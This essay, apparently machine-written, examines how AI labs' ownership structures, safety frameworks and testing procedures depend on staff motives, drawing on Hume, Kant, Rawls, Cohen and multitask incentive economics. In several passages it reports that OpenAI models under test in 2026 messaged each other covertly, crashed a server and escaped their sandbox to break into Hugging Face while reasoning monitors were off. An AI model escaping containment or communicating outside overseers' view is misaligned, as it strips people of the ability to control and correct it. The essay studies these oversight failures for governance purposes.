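# Alignment between an AI lab's governance rules and the motives of its staff

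## What are an AI lab's governance rules, and who has to carry them out?

AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought that advanced AI could do great harm and that the profit motive would not make a company careful enough, so they wrote restraints into their firms' charters and ownership structures. The labs later published policies on testing dangerous models and adopted internal policies on what employees may see, say and report.

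An AI lab's governance rules are the binding or declared rules by which it governs itself. Its employees have to carry them out. For example, a ban on releasing dangerous models has no effect until somebody finds out whether a particular model is dangerous, writes the finding down and gives it to a person with the power to stop the launch. Any of these people may do the job well or badly for reasons that aren't in the rules, such as their salaries, shares, convictions or friendships.

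### Three layers of rule

Ownership is the outermost layer, since it determines who appoints the directors and what they must care about. OpenAI has had three arrangements. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders and whose directors owe their duties to a charitable purpose. OpenAI's purpose, its "mission", is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. Donations did not cover the cost of the research, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit company under its control, in which investors and employees could hold a stake. Their returns were capped at 100 times the original stake, and any profit above that would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

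OpenAI's present structure dates from 28 October 2025 and no longer caps investors' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation controls the company through special voting rights, which let it appoint every director and replace any of them at any time.

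The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions before they allowed OpenAI's conversion. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the conversion, thinks the most important condition is that directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can demand safeguards or halt a release. The group also points to two weaknesses. OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security", and by September 2026 all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so almost all of them were overseeing a board they belonged to.

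Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation (PBC). The fullest legal account is a Harvard Law Review chapter, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which predates OpenAI's conversion. It explains that Delaware PBC law lets directors put the public purpose ahead of profit but does little to make them do so, because courts defer to directors on how to balance the two. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees serve one-year terms and elect one another. The Trust holds a special class of shares with the right to elect three of five directors, which according to the chapter took effect by 2025 at the latest. The chapter finds it odd that the power to sue the trustees lies with Anthropic itself and its larger stockholders, since stockholders have little reason to sue a trustee who allows something unsafe and profitable. The Trust gained more direct influence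 over safety policy in April 2026, when Anthropic gave it the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

An engineer's day-to-day rules come from the lab's safety framework, a published policy stating which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. In these frameworks, the lab names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold at which it becomes a serious threat, and ties safeguards to that threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the capacity of AI to speed up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives someone with only basic training meaningful help in making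 a known biological threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, and it must stop development until it has worked out what those safeguards are.

These documents change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, its fifth version since February. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original promise to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready, which the February rewrite dropped. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its own framework. The documents also differ in legal force. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet Californian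 and European law, and breaching it can bring penalties in California. Not For Private Gain considers it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. If that is right, OpenAI's stricter promises are less enforceable than its weaker ones.

Conduct and confidentiality policies are the rules that apply most directly to individual employees. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework and ask for a summary of a model's test results, within limits for sensitive material. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, offers more than one recipient, and sends complaints about the official in charge of the policy to at least one board member. It also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses (agreements not to criticise the company) in a way that would keep staff from raising safety concerns in public. Other policies restrict what employees know. OpenAI's security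 controls limit each employee's access to what the job requires, which is sensible protection against theft but also means that few colleagues can check a tester's work.

### From test to release

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might help an amateur make a biological weapon. OpenAI requires a test before release, and someone must first decide whether the framework covers the model. It covers every major new model, but covers a minor update only if its abilities have jumped unexpectedly, and somebody has to notice the jump. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, decides doubtful cases.

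Staff then design the test. Specialists write questions that cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and staff decide in advance what score will count as a warning. Staff already have a lot of discretion at this point. If the questions are slightly too hard or the warning score slightly too high, a dangerous model will look harmless, and a director with no training in biology could read the whole test without noticing the problem.

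Software runs much of the testing, but the score depends on how hard the testers work to bring out what the model can do, which is called elicitation. OpenAI's framework calls for the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available supporting software. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk small, and it may well have been. But the company knew of the gap because an internal report had disclosed it, and no one could have detected it from the scores alone.

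Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, along with any observations they think worth adding. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study, for instance by outside experts. The framework leaves this to "holistic judgment", including about how far to trust the test. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards, and the group judges whether these are enough. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for a year at a time.

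The group only recommends. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release and may do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and that its questions had held up other models too. Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, adds that the committee consists of part-time directors, and found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to helping them. The directors can ask for more information, but they first have to suspect that something is missing.

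OpenAI has since added a safety review each time a model moves from research to use inside the company and from there to the public, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but this wording doesn't specify who chooses which ones the group sees.

Anthropic's process is different in form, but it also starts with staff. Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with training and release. The board and the Trust usually learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only when the case for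 going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers rival models already pose. However, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and a colleague is probably better placed than a trustee to find a flaw in the assessment.

Events at OpenAI in the months before July 2026 suggest how much people below board level can decide. That July, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain has pieced together what led up to this, largely from details OpenAI released. As early as May, a team noticed that supposedly separate AI agents were exchanging messages, but did not grasp what it meant. In early July the agents crashed an internal server, and staff patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that read a model's reasoning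 for signs of trouble were not running on those tests. The campaigners write with hindsight, and each choice may have looked routine to the person making it. It is not public whether the Safety and Security Committee knew of any of these choices.

### Why the rules depend on staff

The people who ran the tests knew things that no report contained, and a board can act only on what reaches it. Outside assessors narrow this gap somewhat. OpenAI agreed to admit four such organisations in November 2026, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says they will rely partly on discussions with the company's own researchers and engineers.

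Even with better reporting, staff would still have to use their judgement. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and no rewording could replace that phrase with a number for a model nobody has built yet, so staff have to decide what is sufficient. They also influence the wording of the rules, since the Safety Advisory Group reviews every proposed change to the framework before the leadership decides on it.

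An ordinary employer would replace staff it distrusted, but an AI lab would find this hard. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI startups are unusually dependent on scarce talent. The threat of a mass departure helped bring back OpenAI's chief executive within days of the board dismissing him in November 2023.

So it matters why employees use their discretion as they do. In everyday speech, people confuse incentives with motives. An incentive is an external reward or penalty for an action, such as pay, promotion or dismissal. An OpenAI engineer who holds shares, for example, has an incentive to see a profitable model launched on time. A motive is a person's reason for acting, which may be an incentive, a belief, a loyalty or a moral commitment. Two testers can run the same biology test with the same care, one because she fears a pandemic and the other because she wants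 a promotion. Nobody will be able to tell their motives apart until careful testing produces an unwelcome result.

Norms, the unwritten expectations about behavior that colleagues uphold through approval and disapproval, are harder to see from outside. Anthropic's policy requires the company to invite internal criticism of each draft Risk Report, but norms determine whether colleagues respect or avoid the person who writes the harshest comment. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made norms part of a legal case when the state sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that he spoke of an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The allegation is unproven, and the company's published framework can't settle it.

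An ethos is a set of shared motives and norms that leads people to act on a principle when no rule requires them to. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June 2026, during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". They may have read the rules correctly, but a team with a strong ethos of caution would have stopped anyway.

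Divergence is the gap between what the rules require and what staff want or do, and staff can be either less strict or stricter than the rules. Employees may want to launch a model that the rules would hold back because they own shares, are proud of the work, or sincerely think the test is silly. They may also object to a launch that management has approved in full compliance with the framework. The remedies for these two kinds of divergence conflict. Close supervision and the threat of dismissal may stop an engineer from cutting a test short, but may also keep a colleague from saying that the test is too weak.

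A lab could try to hire people who care about the purpose of its rules, and trust them with the discretion they will have anyway. Or it could accept people's motives as they are and set up pay, checks and penalties so that even those who don't care about that purpose comply. The choice depends on whether staff need to share the purpose of the rules or only need to obey them.

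## Must staff share the purpose of the rules, or is it enough that they obey them?

Philosophers have argued about a version of this question for centuries, mostly with states and citizens in mind. Some think well-designed institutions can get good results out of selfish people. Others think people who don't believe in a principle will follow it only as far as someone can enforce it.

### Rules for knaves and devils

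The best-known case for designing rules around selfish people is the Scottish philosopher David Hume's 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*. Hume endorsed a maxim of earlier political writers that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man "a knave" who cares only about his private interest. The designer then arranges offices and checks so that greedy and ambitious men serve the public while serving themselves. Hume thought that a constitution that relies on the good will of rulers gives no security at all.

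Hume found it strange that the maxim "every man must be supposed a knave" could be true in politics but false in fact. He explained this by how people behave in groups. A sense of honour restrains a man who acts alone, but a member of a party can count on his own side's approval for whatever helps it, and he soon learns to ignore everyone else. This seems to apply to companies too. An engineer who would never lie to a friend might still soften a test report if her whole team wants to launch and will thank her for the change.

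Immanuel Kant went further in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He claimed that even a nation of devils could set up a state, as long as they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws that protect him but secretly wants to exempt himself from them. A good constitution sets these selfish inclinations against one another, so that the devils behave in public as if they had none. Kant didn't think this would make them good, but he thought a good constitution tends to improve people's morals, so it would be a mistake to wait for moral people before writing one.

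Kant's solution works best when the law can describe the conduct it forbids, other people can see a violation, and the penalty outweighs the gain. Theft fits fairly well. The biology test described earlier, with its questions slightly too hard and its warning score slightly too high, doesn't fit at all. The tester has broken no identifiable rule, so a purely self-interested person in her job would have no penalty to fear. A state can get by if most citizens keep their outward conduct within the law, but an AI lab also needs its staff to judge well.

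### Rawls's division of labour

John Rawls, an American philosopher, gave institutions the central role in justice without assuming that people are knaves. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he worked out which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it and so couldn't favour themselves. These principles apply to what Rawls called the basic structure, the way a society's major institutions fit together, including the constitution, property law, the organisation of the economy and the family.

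Iason Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, gives two reasons why Rawls singled out the institutions of the basic structure. They deeply affect people's chances in life, and a society needs them to preserve "background justice". Even if each bargain is fair, many together can make some people so poor that they must take whatever terms the rich offer, and only institutions such as taxation can correct this. Outside the basic structure, people are largely free to pursue their own aims. Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, argues that AI systems now form part of the basic structure where courts, lenders and welfare offices rely on them. His argument is mainly about the systems and their effects on citizens, but he also concludes from it that the people who develop and deploy them have a duty to test them beforehand and explain in non-technical terms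 how they perform.

Rawls's most debated principle is the difference principle, under which inequalities of income and wealth are just only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible. Suppose a society could either pay everyone £20,000 or pay surgeons £60,000 and cleaners £25,000. The second option is possible because the higher pay draws more people into surgery and the whole economy gains. Under the difference principle, the unequal arrangement is preferable because the cleaners earn more.

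On the usual reading of Rawls, the government sets taxes and regulations so that the market helps the worst off as much as possible, and a surgeon may then look for the best-paid job. She supports the institutions out of a sense of justice and would vote to keep them, so she isn't a knave. But her sense of justice doesn't affect the salary she asks for.

### Cohen's incentives argument

G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, thought that this combination of attitudes was incoherent. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, began with a British tax cut of 1988, which lowered the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Its defenders had an argument that Rawls's followers could not easily dismiss:

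1. Inequalities are justified when they make the worst off better off.
2. When the top rate is 40%, talented rich people produce more than they do at 60%, and the worst off gain as a result.
3. Therefore, the government should not raise the top rate back to 60%.

Cohen accepted a version of the first premise and granted the second for the sake of argument. But he objected that the talented rich themselves make the second premise true by deciding to work less if the tax goes up.

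Cohen compared the argument with one for paying a kidnapper. Children should be with their parents, this kidnapper will return the child only for money, and so the parents should pay. A family friend can say this without shame. When the kidnapper says it, the premises are still true, but he is citing as a fact something he chose to bring about. Cohen admitted that withholding labour is very different from withholding a child, and he meant the comparison only to show that an argument can look worse when the speaker makes one of its premises true.

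He generalized this into what he called the interpersonal test, under which an argument fully justifies a policy only if any member of the society could put it to any other. Suppose a rich man tells a poor woman that his taxes should stay low, and she asks why he would work less if the tax rate were 60%. He has a good answer if he needs the money to do the job well, or if the work would make his life bleak without it. If he would just prefer to have more, he can't expect her to accept his answer. And if he thinks he owes her no answer, he isn't treating her as a member of the same community.

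Cohen's argument against Rawls begins with Rawls's description of a just society, where citizens accept the difference principle and act on it in their daily lives as well as when they vote. The principle permits an inequality if it is necessary to help the worst off. Cohen distinguishes two readings of "necessary". On the strict reading, an inequality is necessary only if the worst off would need it whatever people chose to do. On the lax reading, it is enough that they need it given what talented people are willing to do. High pay for a talented person who could do the same work for less is usually necessary only in the lax sense, because her own refusal to work for less makes it necessary. If she sincerely accepts the principle, she can't use that refusal to justify the extra money.

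Cohen imagines a doctor who could get a hospital post at £40,000 a year but believes that about £15,000 would cover what he needs for the job and compensate him for its special burdens. If he takes the full salary, he can't say "with a straight face" that he is resolved to act justly, since the other £25,000 could have gone to people who need it more. No government can fix this by itself, because it doesn't know the lowest salary each doctor would accept, and high taxes might lead him to work less. Cohen concludes that a just society needs an ethos as well as just laws.

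This conclusion is less severe than it sounds. Cohen had no objection to extra pay for unpleasant work, or to people giving some special weight to their own interests. He also didn't expect people to think about the poor whenever they make an economic decision, because in a society with the right ethos they would mostly follow its norms out of habit. And he thought it would be reckless to abolish incentives in an actual society where talented people insist on them, just as it can be right to pay a kidnapper. In Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009), a contributor recalls telling Cohen that the difference principle was merely a compromise with injustice that we sometimes have to make, and that Cohen agreed.

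### Do principles of justice apply to personal choices?

The most common reply to Cohen is the basic structure objection, which holds that principles of justice apply to institutions and not to the choices people make within them. On this view, a doctor who pays his taxes has done what justice requires, whatever salary he negotiates.

Cohen answered in later work that Rawls had no consistent way to say what belongs to the basic structure. If it consists only of institutions backed by legal force, it excludes the customs of family life, even though a custom that leaves women with all the housework can affect their lives as deeply as any law. If it includes whatever deeply affects people's lives, it has to include those customs. But those customs consist of people's everyday choices, so it becomes hard to exclude the choices people make in the labour market. Feminist critics of Rawls had already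 made the point about the family, and Cohen drew on their work.

In *Is the Basic Structure Basic?* (2006), Samuel Scheffler defends Rawls by arguing that Cohen overestimates what follows from restricting justice to institutions. In Scheffler's view, the restriction doesn't commit Rawls to meagre redistribution or to a society in which people may pursue their selfish interests without limit.

Rawls had a more practical reason to focus on institutions: individuals can't preserve background justice however hard they try. He gave the example of inheritance. It would make no sense to ask parents to adjust their bequests according to the combined effect of all bequests on the next generation, because no parent could work this out. A tax authority, however, can change the rules as the effects appear. Rawls's defenders add that a qualified doctor may be able to do his job for £15,000, but might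 never have studied medicine if that had been the salary. Cohen could reply that an ethos would also influence the choice of career, but the doctor example still makes it much harder to establish his claim that the same benefits are available without incentives.

Andrew Williams raised a different objection in 1998. He argued that a rule of justice must be public, meaning that people can know that it applies to them, what it requires, and whether others are complying. Tax law more or less passes this test, but Cohen's ethos doesn't, because it makes exceptions for burdensome work and for a reasonable degree of self-interest. If a doctor asks for £30,000 and says the job is stressful, his colleagues can't tell whether he is following the ethos or exploiting it, and he may not be sure himself. Cohen replied that justice does not need this much precision. In wartime Britain, people expected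 one another to do their bit for the war effort. Nobody could have said exactly how much that was, but the expectation still affected what people did.

Williams's objection seems strongest when one asks why it should matter whether others comply. *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives* (2019) answers that some duties of justice bind a person only if other people do their share. On this view, a talented person who accepts the market wage while everyone else does the same wrongs nobody. But the paper makes an exception for some duties that people owe to third parties as well as to one another. These duties don't depend on reciprocity. The exception matters for an AI lab because most of the people at risk from a badly tested model don't work there.

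### The argument applied to a lab

Cohen was writing about income tax, and it is an extrapolation to apply his argument to the staff of an AI lab. The lab version would look like this:

1. The lab should put safety before profit, and should grow fast only if its mission requires it.
2. Unless the lab grows fast, it can't pay its best researchers what they demand. They will leave, and the lab won't be able to pursue its mission without them.
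3. Therefore, the lab should grow fast.

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic wrote something like the first premise into their companies' purposes, and many employees presumably agree with it. But some may have taken the job for the interesting work and good pay. Cohen's argument shows people that their conduct conflicts with a principle they accept, so it has no force against an employee who never accepted the premise.

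The second premise depends on the researchers' own choices. A manager can reasonably say that the lab has to pay the market rate, because she doesn't control what researchers ask for. It would be odd for a researcher to say this about himself, since he decides what to ask for. Cohen noticed that the rich described their own intentions as though they were facts of sociology. If a member of the public asked the researcher why the lab must release models so quickly, and he answered "because otherwise people like me would leave", that person could then ask why he would leave. He might say that a less careful person would replace him. That may be a good reason to stay, but it doesn't explain why he needs so much money to do so.

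However, staff pay is only one of the things that make the second premise true. If every researcher at OpenAI accepted a civil servant's salary, the company would still need money for chips, its investors would still expect a return, and its rivals would still be releasing models. It follows only that staff who accept the first premise can't treat the commercial pressure created by their own demands as forced on the lab. How much of the pressure they create is an empirical question about pay and shareholdings.

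Another problem is that one researcher who takes a pay cut won't slow the lab down. Cohen anticipated this problem, saying he was asking how talented people in general would behave in a just society, rather than what a lone believer should do in an unjust one. By analogy, the argument is a criticism of the staff as a group, and doesn't show that any particular employee ought to give up her bonus while her colleagues keep theirs.

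The distinction between strict and lax readings is more useful, I think, when applied to the work itself.

Suppose a safety framework calls for the most thorough testing that is practicable before a launch. An obedient tester runs as many tests as she can before the launch date and truthfully reports that she has complied. A tester who cares about the rule's purpose would notice that her colleagues chose that date because they wanted an early launch. More testing is impracticable only if the date is fixed, so she would ask them to move it. Both testers obey the rule as written, but the lab learns more about its model from the second.

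### How a lab differs from a society

People choose to join a lab, whereas most people grow up in their society and can't easily leave it. A liberal state should therefore be careful about demanding that its citizens share a moral outlook. A lab has more freedom to demand this of its staff, just as an animal charity may turn away an applicant who doesn't care about animals. But choice also protects employees. If a lab knowingly hires someone who works only for money, it can expect him to do what his contract says, but it can hardly complain later that he doesn't share its moral outlook.

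A lab is also much smaller than a society, which weakens Williams's objection. A biologist can read a colleague's test questions and judge whether the colleague was trying, even if neither could write down a precise standard. But she needs access to the questions, which security rules often restrict. As Hume's remarks about parties suggest, a small group also has another disadvantage, since colleagues who work closely together and all want the same launch may be the least inclined to disapprove of a weak test.

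The difference in influence matters more. Rawls could say that no parent can foresee how her bequest will affect the next generation. But a tester who leaves out the hardest part of a test can often foresee that the company might release a model with a dangerous ability nobody noticed. So Rawls's practical reason for leaving justice to institutions doesn't excuse her. It still helps excuse a researcher who asks for a high salary, since his salary alone has almost no effect on how fast the lab grows. Cohen's argument therefore applies better to how staff do their jobs than to what they earn.

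Finally, the difference principle is about the distribution of income, while a safety framework is about risk. A government that sets taxes badly can correct them in the next budget, but a lab may not get a second chance after a catastrophe. This makes it hard to rely on penalties, since a penalty imposed after the disaster comes too late to be of much use. Self-interest may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe either, even though staff would suffer from it like everyone else and even Kant's devils want to survive. An employee receives the whole of her own bonus but bears only a small share of the risk she imposes on everybody, so a selfish person could decide that the risk is worth taking.

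Risk also makes it harder to accuse people of bad faith. Cohen's doctor knows that he could live on less, but a researcher who wants to release a model may sincerely believe that the danger is small, or that the world is safer if a careful lab stays ahead of its rivals. She may be wrong, but she isn't betraying a principle she claims to hold. An ethos of caution would make her look harder for evidence against her view, but she would still have to judge what that evidence shows.

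### Three possible answers

Someone who thinks obedience is enough can accept that today's rules leave staff a lot of discretion, and reply that the lab should design better rules. For example, it could have two separate teams test each model, pay each team for every confirmed danger that the other missed, and let outsiders decide which dangers count as confirmed. Even a purely selfish tester would have a reason to test hard. Such a system doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity, which a lab can't verify and which may fade as the company grows. It is also fairer to employees, since an employer is entitled only to their work, not their consciences.

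But somebody has to decide how hard the tests should be, how large the payments are and which outsiders to appoint, and these people have discretion too. Obedience also can't always be separated from motive. If a rule tells staff to use their best judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient, an employee who doesn't really try to answer the question hasn't obeyed it, and trying is already a good part of what following an ethos would involve.

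This leads to the view that a lab needs an ethos wherever its rules leave discretion. Rules are written for situations people foresaw, and the most dangerous situations at an AI lab may be ones nobody foresaw. OpenAI can write a new rule after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, but that rule comes too late for the evaluation that its responders saw no need to stop. This view does not require staff to be saints or to debate the mission before every decision. As in Cohen's just society, it would be enough if caution were a habit that colleagues expected of one another. The weakness, which Williams identified, is that a lab can announce that it has such an ethos, but neither the board nor the public can reliably check.

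On a more modest view, only some roles need people who share the purpose of the rules. Courts work roughly this way. Each lawyer may argue for whoever pays her, because the judge is supposed to care about reaching a just verdict. A lab's equivalent of judges would be the people whose decisions have serious consequences and are hard for anyone else to check, such as those who design the tests, sit on the Safety Advisory Group or make the final decision on release. An engineer whose code has to pass automatic checks could be as selfish as Hume's knave without doing much harm. The lab could then ask less of most employees and focus its hiring effort on the roles where motives matter most.

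The modest view requires the lab to know in advance which roles are critical. The events before the Hugging Face break-in suggest that this is difficult. The employees who patched a crashed server and resumed the tests probably didn't think of their roles as critical. A lab that learned from this would expand its list of critical roles to include much of the technical staff, and the modest view would then differ little from the demand for a general ethos. The lab would also have to supervise some employees as potential knaves while trusting others who work beside them. Experiments could test whether it can do so without crowding out the care of the people it trusts.

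## How do pay, monitoring and agreement with a rule change what staff do?

An employee who believes in safety testing may still do little of it if her employer rewards other work. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with teachers, salespeople and builders in mind. It can arise even when nobody is selfish, if the employer can measure some parts of a job better than others.

### Pay for the part of the job a manager can see

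The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage when standard theory suggested paying them for results. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill pupils in the basic skills that the tests covered and to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly. (One teacher in South Carolina went further in 1989 and passed the test answers to her geography classes to improve her own rating.)

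An AI lab has a similar problem with shipping and care. A manager can see at once whether staff have finished features and met launch dates, but may never learn how hard a tester looked for dangers that a routine test would miss.

A simplified version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows what happens when pay rewards only shipping. An employee puts effort x into shipping and effort y into care. Each unit of shipping earns her b, which stands for bonuses, promotion and whatever else depends on visible output. Each unit of care is worth m to her because of her own motives, such as a fear of pandemics. Her effort costs her

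(x² + y²)/2 + g·x·y

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort on a task is harder than the one before. The number g measures how far work on one task makes the other more costly. If g is 0, the tasks don't interfere with each other, and as g approaches 1 they compete for the same time and attention. She chooses x and y to make her total benefit, minus this cost, as large as possible:

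b·x + m·y − (x² + y²)/2 − g·x·y

At her best choice, a little more of either task is worth exactly what it costs her. This gives two conditions:

b = x + g·y

m = y + g·x

Putting y = m − g·x into the upper condition and solving for x, and then doing the same for y, gives

x = (b − g·m)/(1 − g²)

y = (m − g·b)/(1 − g²)

Effort can't be negative, so the formulas apply as long as neither result is below zero.

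Suppose that g = 0.5 and m = 1. If b = 1, the tester puts 0.67 into each task. If the lab doubles b to 2, her effort on shipping rises to 2 and her effort on care falls to 0. Her motive is as strong as before, and she could truthfully say in a staff survey that safety matters to her as much as ever. But she now gives up twice as much in rewards for any effort she spends on care. To bring care back to 0.67 after the pay rise, the lab would need a tester whose motive is 50% stronger (m = 1.5).

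The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on g. If g were 0, care would equal m however large the bonus was. g can also be negative, meaning that work on one task makes the other easier. For example, better software for running a model may also make the model easier to test, so a reward for shipping would increase care. Holmstrom and Milgrom made the same point about teachers: if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, pay based on test scores can help both. At a lab, the two tasks probably compete most in the weeks before a launch, which is also when careful testing matters most.

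Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out the best rate for an employer to set. In the notation used here, and leaving out their allowance for risk, the best b is the value to the lab of a unit of shipping minus g times the value of a unit of care. If the lab values a unit of each at 2 and g is 0.5, the best rate is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. A manager who ignored the value of care would set the rate at 2, and staff would then take no care.

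In a more extreme case, a job is worthless without a task that the employer can't measure at all, and effort on any other task competes directly with effort on that one. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the employer should then pay a fixed wage with no bonus. Their example was a building contractor whose client can easily check whether he finishes on time, but not whether he pays attention to detail. The proof assumes that people take some pleasure in their work, so they will do a certain amount without reward and divide it between tasks as the employer asks. A knave on a fixed wage would do nothing, so Hume's maxim about knaves would be a poor guide to this contract.

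A lab that can't reward care can still limit the work that competes with it. Suppose it bans launches during a fixed testing period, which holds shipping down to 0.67. The employee's care, m − g·x, is then 0.67 again, whether b is 1 or 2. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought many of the rigid rules in bureaucracies exist because bureaucracies can't reward staff accurately and so restrict what they may do. The testing requirements in a safety framework could protect care in the same way. But the ban doesn't reduce the reward for shipping, so an employee with a high b still has a reason to argue for ending the testing period early.

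Holmstrom and Milgrom also proposed putting hard-to-measure tasks in one job and easily measured tasks in another. The lab could then pay its product engineers for results and its testers a fixed salary. They admitted that some tasks can't be separated, because a worker can always work faster by taking less care over details. This is true of much engineering at a lab, where the person who writes the training code also decides how carefully to check it.

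The evidence they cited is mostly about what employers choose. Electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food chains let franchise holders keep at least 90% of sales but typically gave the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonus, although the restaurants were very similar. Both patterns fit the theory, but they don't show how much less care an employee takes when her bonus goes up.

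The size of b is also uncertain for highly paid researchers. An extra $10,000 may matter little to someone who already earns a great deal, but she may care about being first with a result, leading a famous project or the value of her shares. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model best suited to pay over short periods of up to about a year, so it applies less well to rewards that build up over a career. The basic point still holds, because it depends on which work is rewarded and not on the form of the reward.

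### Hiring people who believe in the mission

Instead of lowering b, a lab could try to hire people with a higher m. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and incentives with motivated agents*, analysed organisations whose staff value the mission as well as the pay, mainly with public services and nonprofits in mind. If such an organisation hires people who share its mission, it can use weaker financial incentives, because the work itself provides some of the motivation that would otherwise have to come from a bonus.

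In the simplified model, an employee with m = 1.5 puts 1.33 into care at b = 1, twice as much as a colleague with m = 1. She also ships half as much, 0.33 instead of 0.67. A lab that hires people like her gets more care without paying for it, but launches more slowly.

Besley and Ghatak also warned that staff who joined for one mission may resist a change to another, and that an organisation that relied on their motivation instead of incentives has little else to motivate them with. Suppose an AI lab weakens its mission and an employee's m drops from 1 to 0.5. At b = 1, her care falls from 0.67 to 0, while her shipping rises from 0.67 to 1. Her manager would see only the rise in shipping and might conclude that the change of mission had done no harm.

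That example assumes her motive depends on the lab's mission. A tester who fears pandemics will presumably still fear them after the lab changes its charter. She may test as hard as before but trust management less, which is a different kind of divergence. The lab may not know which kind of employee it has until the mission changes.

It is hard to measure how much a shared mission adds to effort, because people choose their jobs. If staff at a charity work hard, the charity may have attracted hard workers. Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, avoided this problem by assigning people to missions at random. During the 2012 US presidential election, they surveyed students at a college about their politics. About two weeks later, the students began coming in to stuff envelopes. Each student first prepared fundraising letters for the college, which showed how fast they worked. They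 then had the chance to prepare letters to independent voters in Ohio for the campaign they had been assigned, either Obama's or Romney's. Some students got a fixed wage, and others got the same wage plus 50 cents or a dollar for every finished letter.

Students who worked for the candidate they supported (matched students) produced 72% more letters than those who worked for his opponent (mismatched students). Mismatched students were less willing to work at all, and those who did work produced less. Paying per letter raised output by 86% among mismatched students but only 13% among matched ones, and recovered more than two-thirds of the output lost through a poor match. Compared with students who had no strong preference, matched students produced roughly a quarter more and mismatched students 43% less. A campaign choosing workers would therefore have gained more from avoiding the other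 candidate's supporters than from finding its own.

Because Carpenter and Gong assigned the students at random, the experiment is good evidence that agreement with a mission causes people to work harder. Its finding that pay raised the effort of mismatched workers is much less relevant to a lab, because the researchers could count the letters and paid for exactly the output that the campaigns wanted. A lab that can't measure how carefully an indifferent tester works can't pay her for care in this way. If it pays her to ship instead, the multitask model predicts that she will take less care.

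The size of the effect may also be different in an AI lab. Stuffing envelopes is dull, so students had little reason to do it well apart from the money and the cause. A well-paid researcher who doesn't care about the lab's mission may still work long hours because the problems interest her. Sharing the mission might change which problems she works on more than how hard she works.

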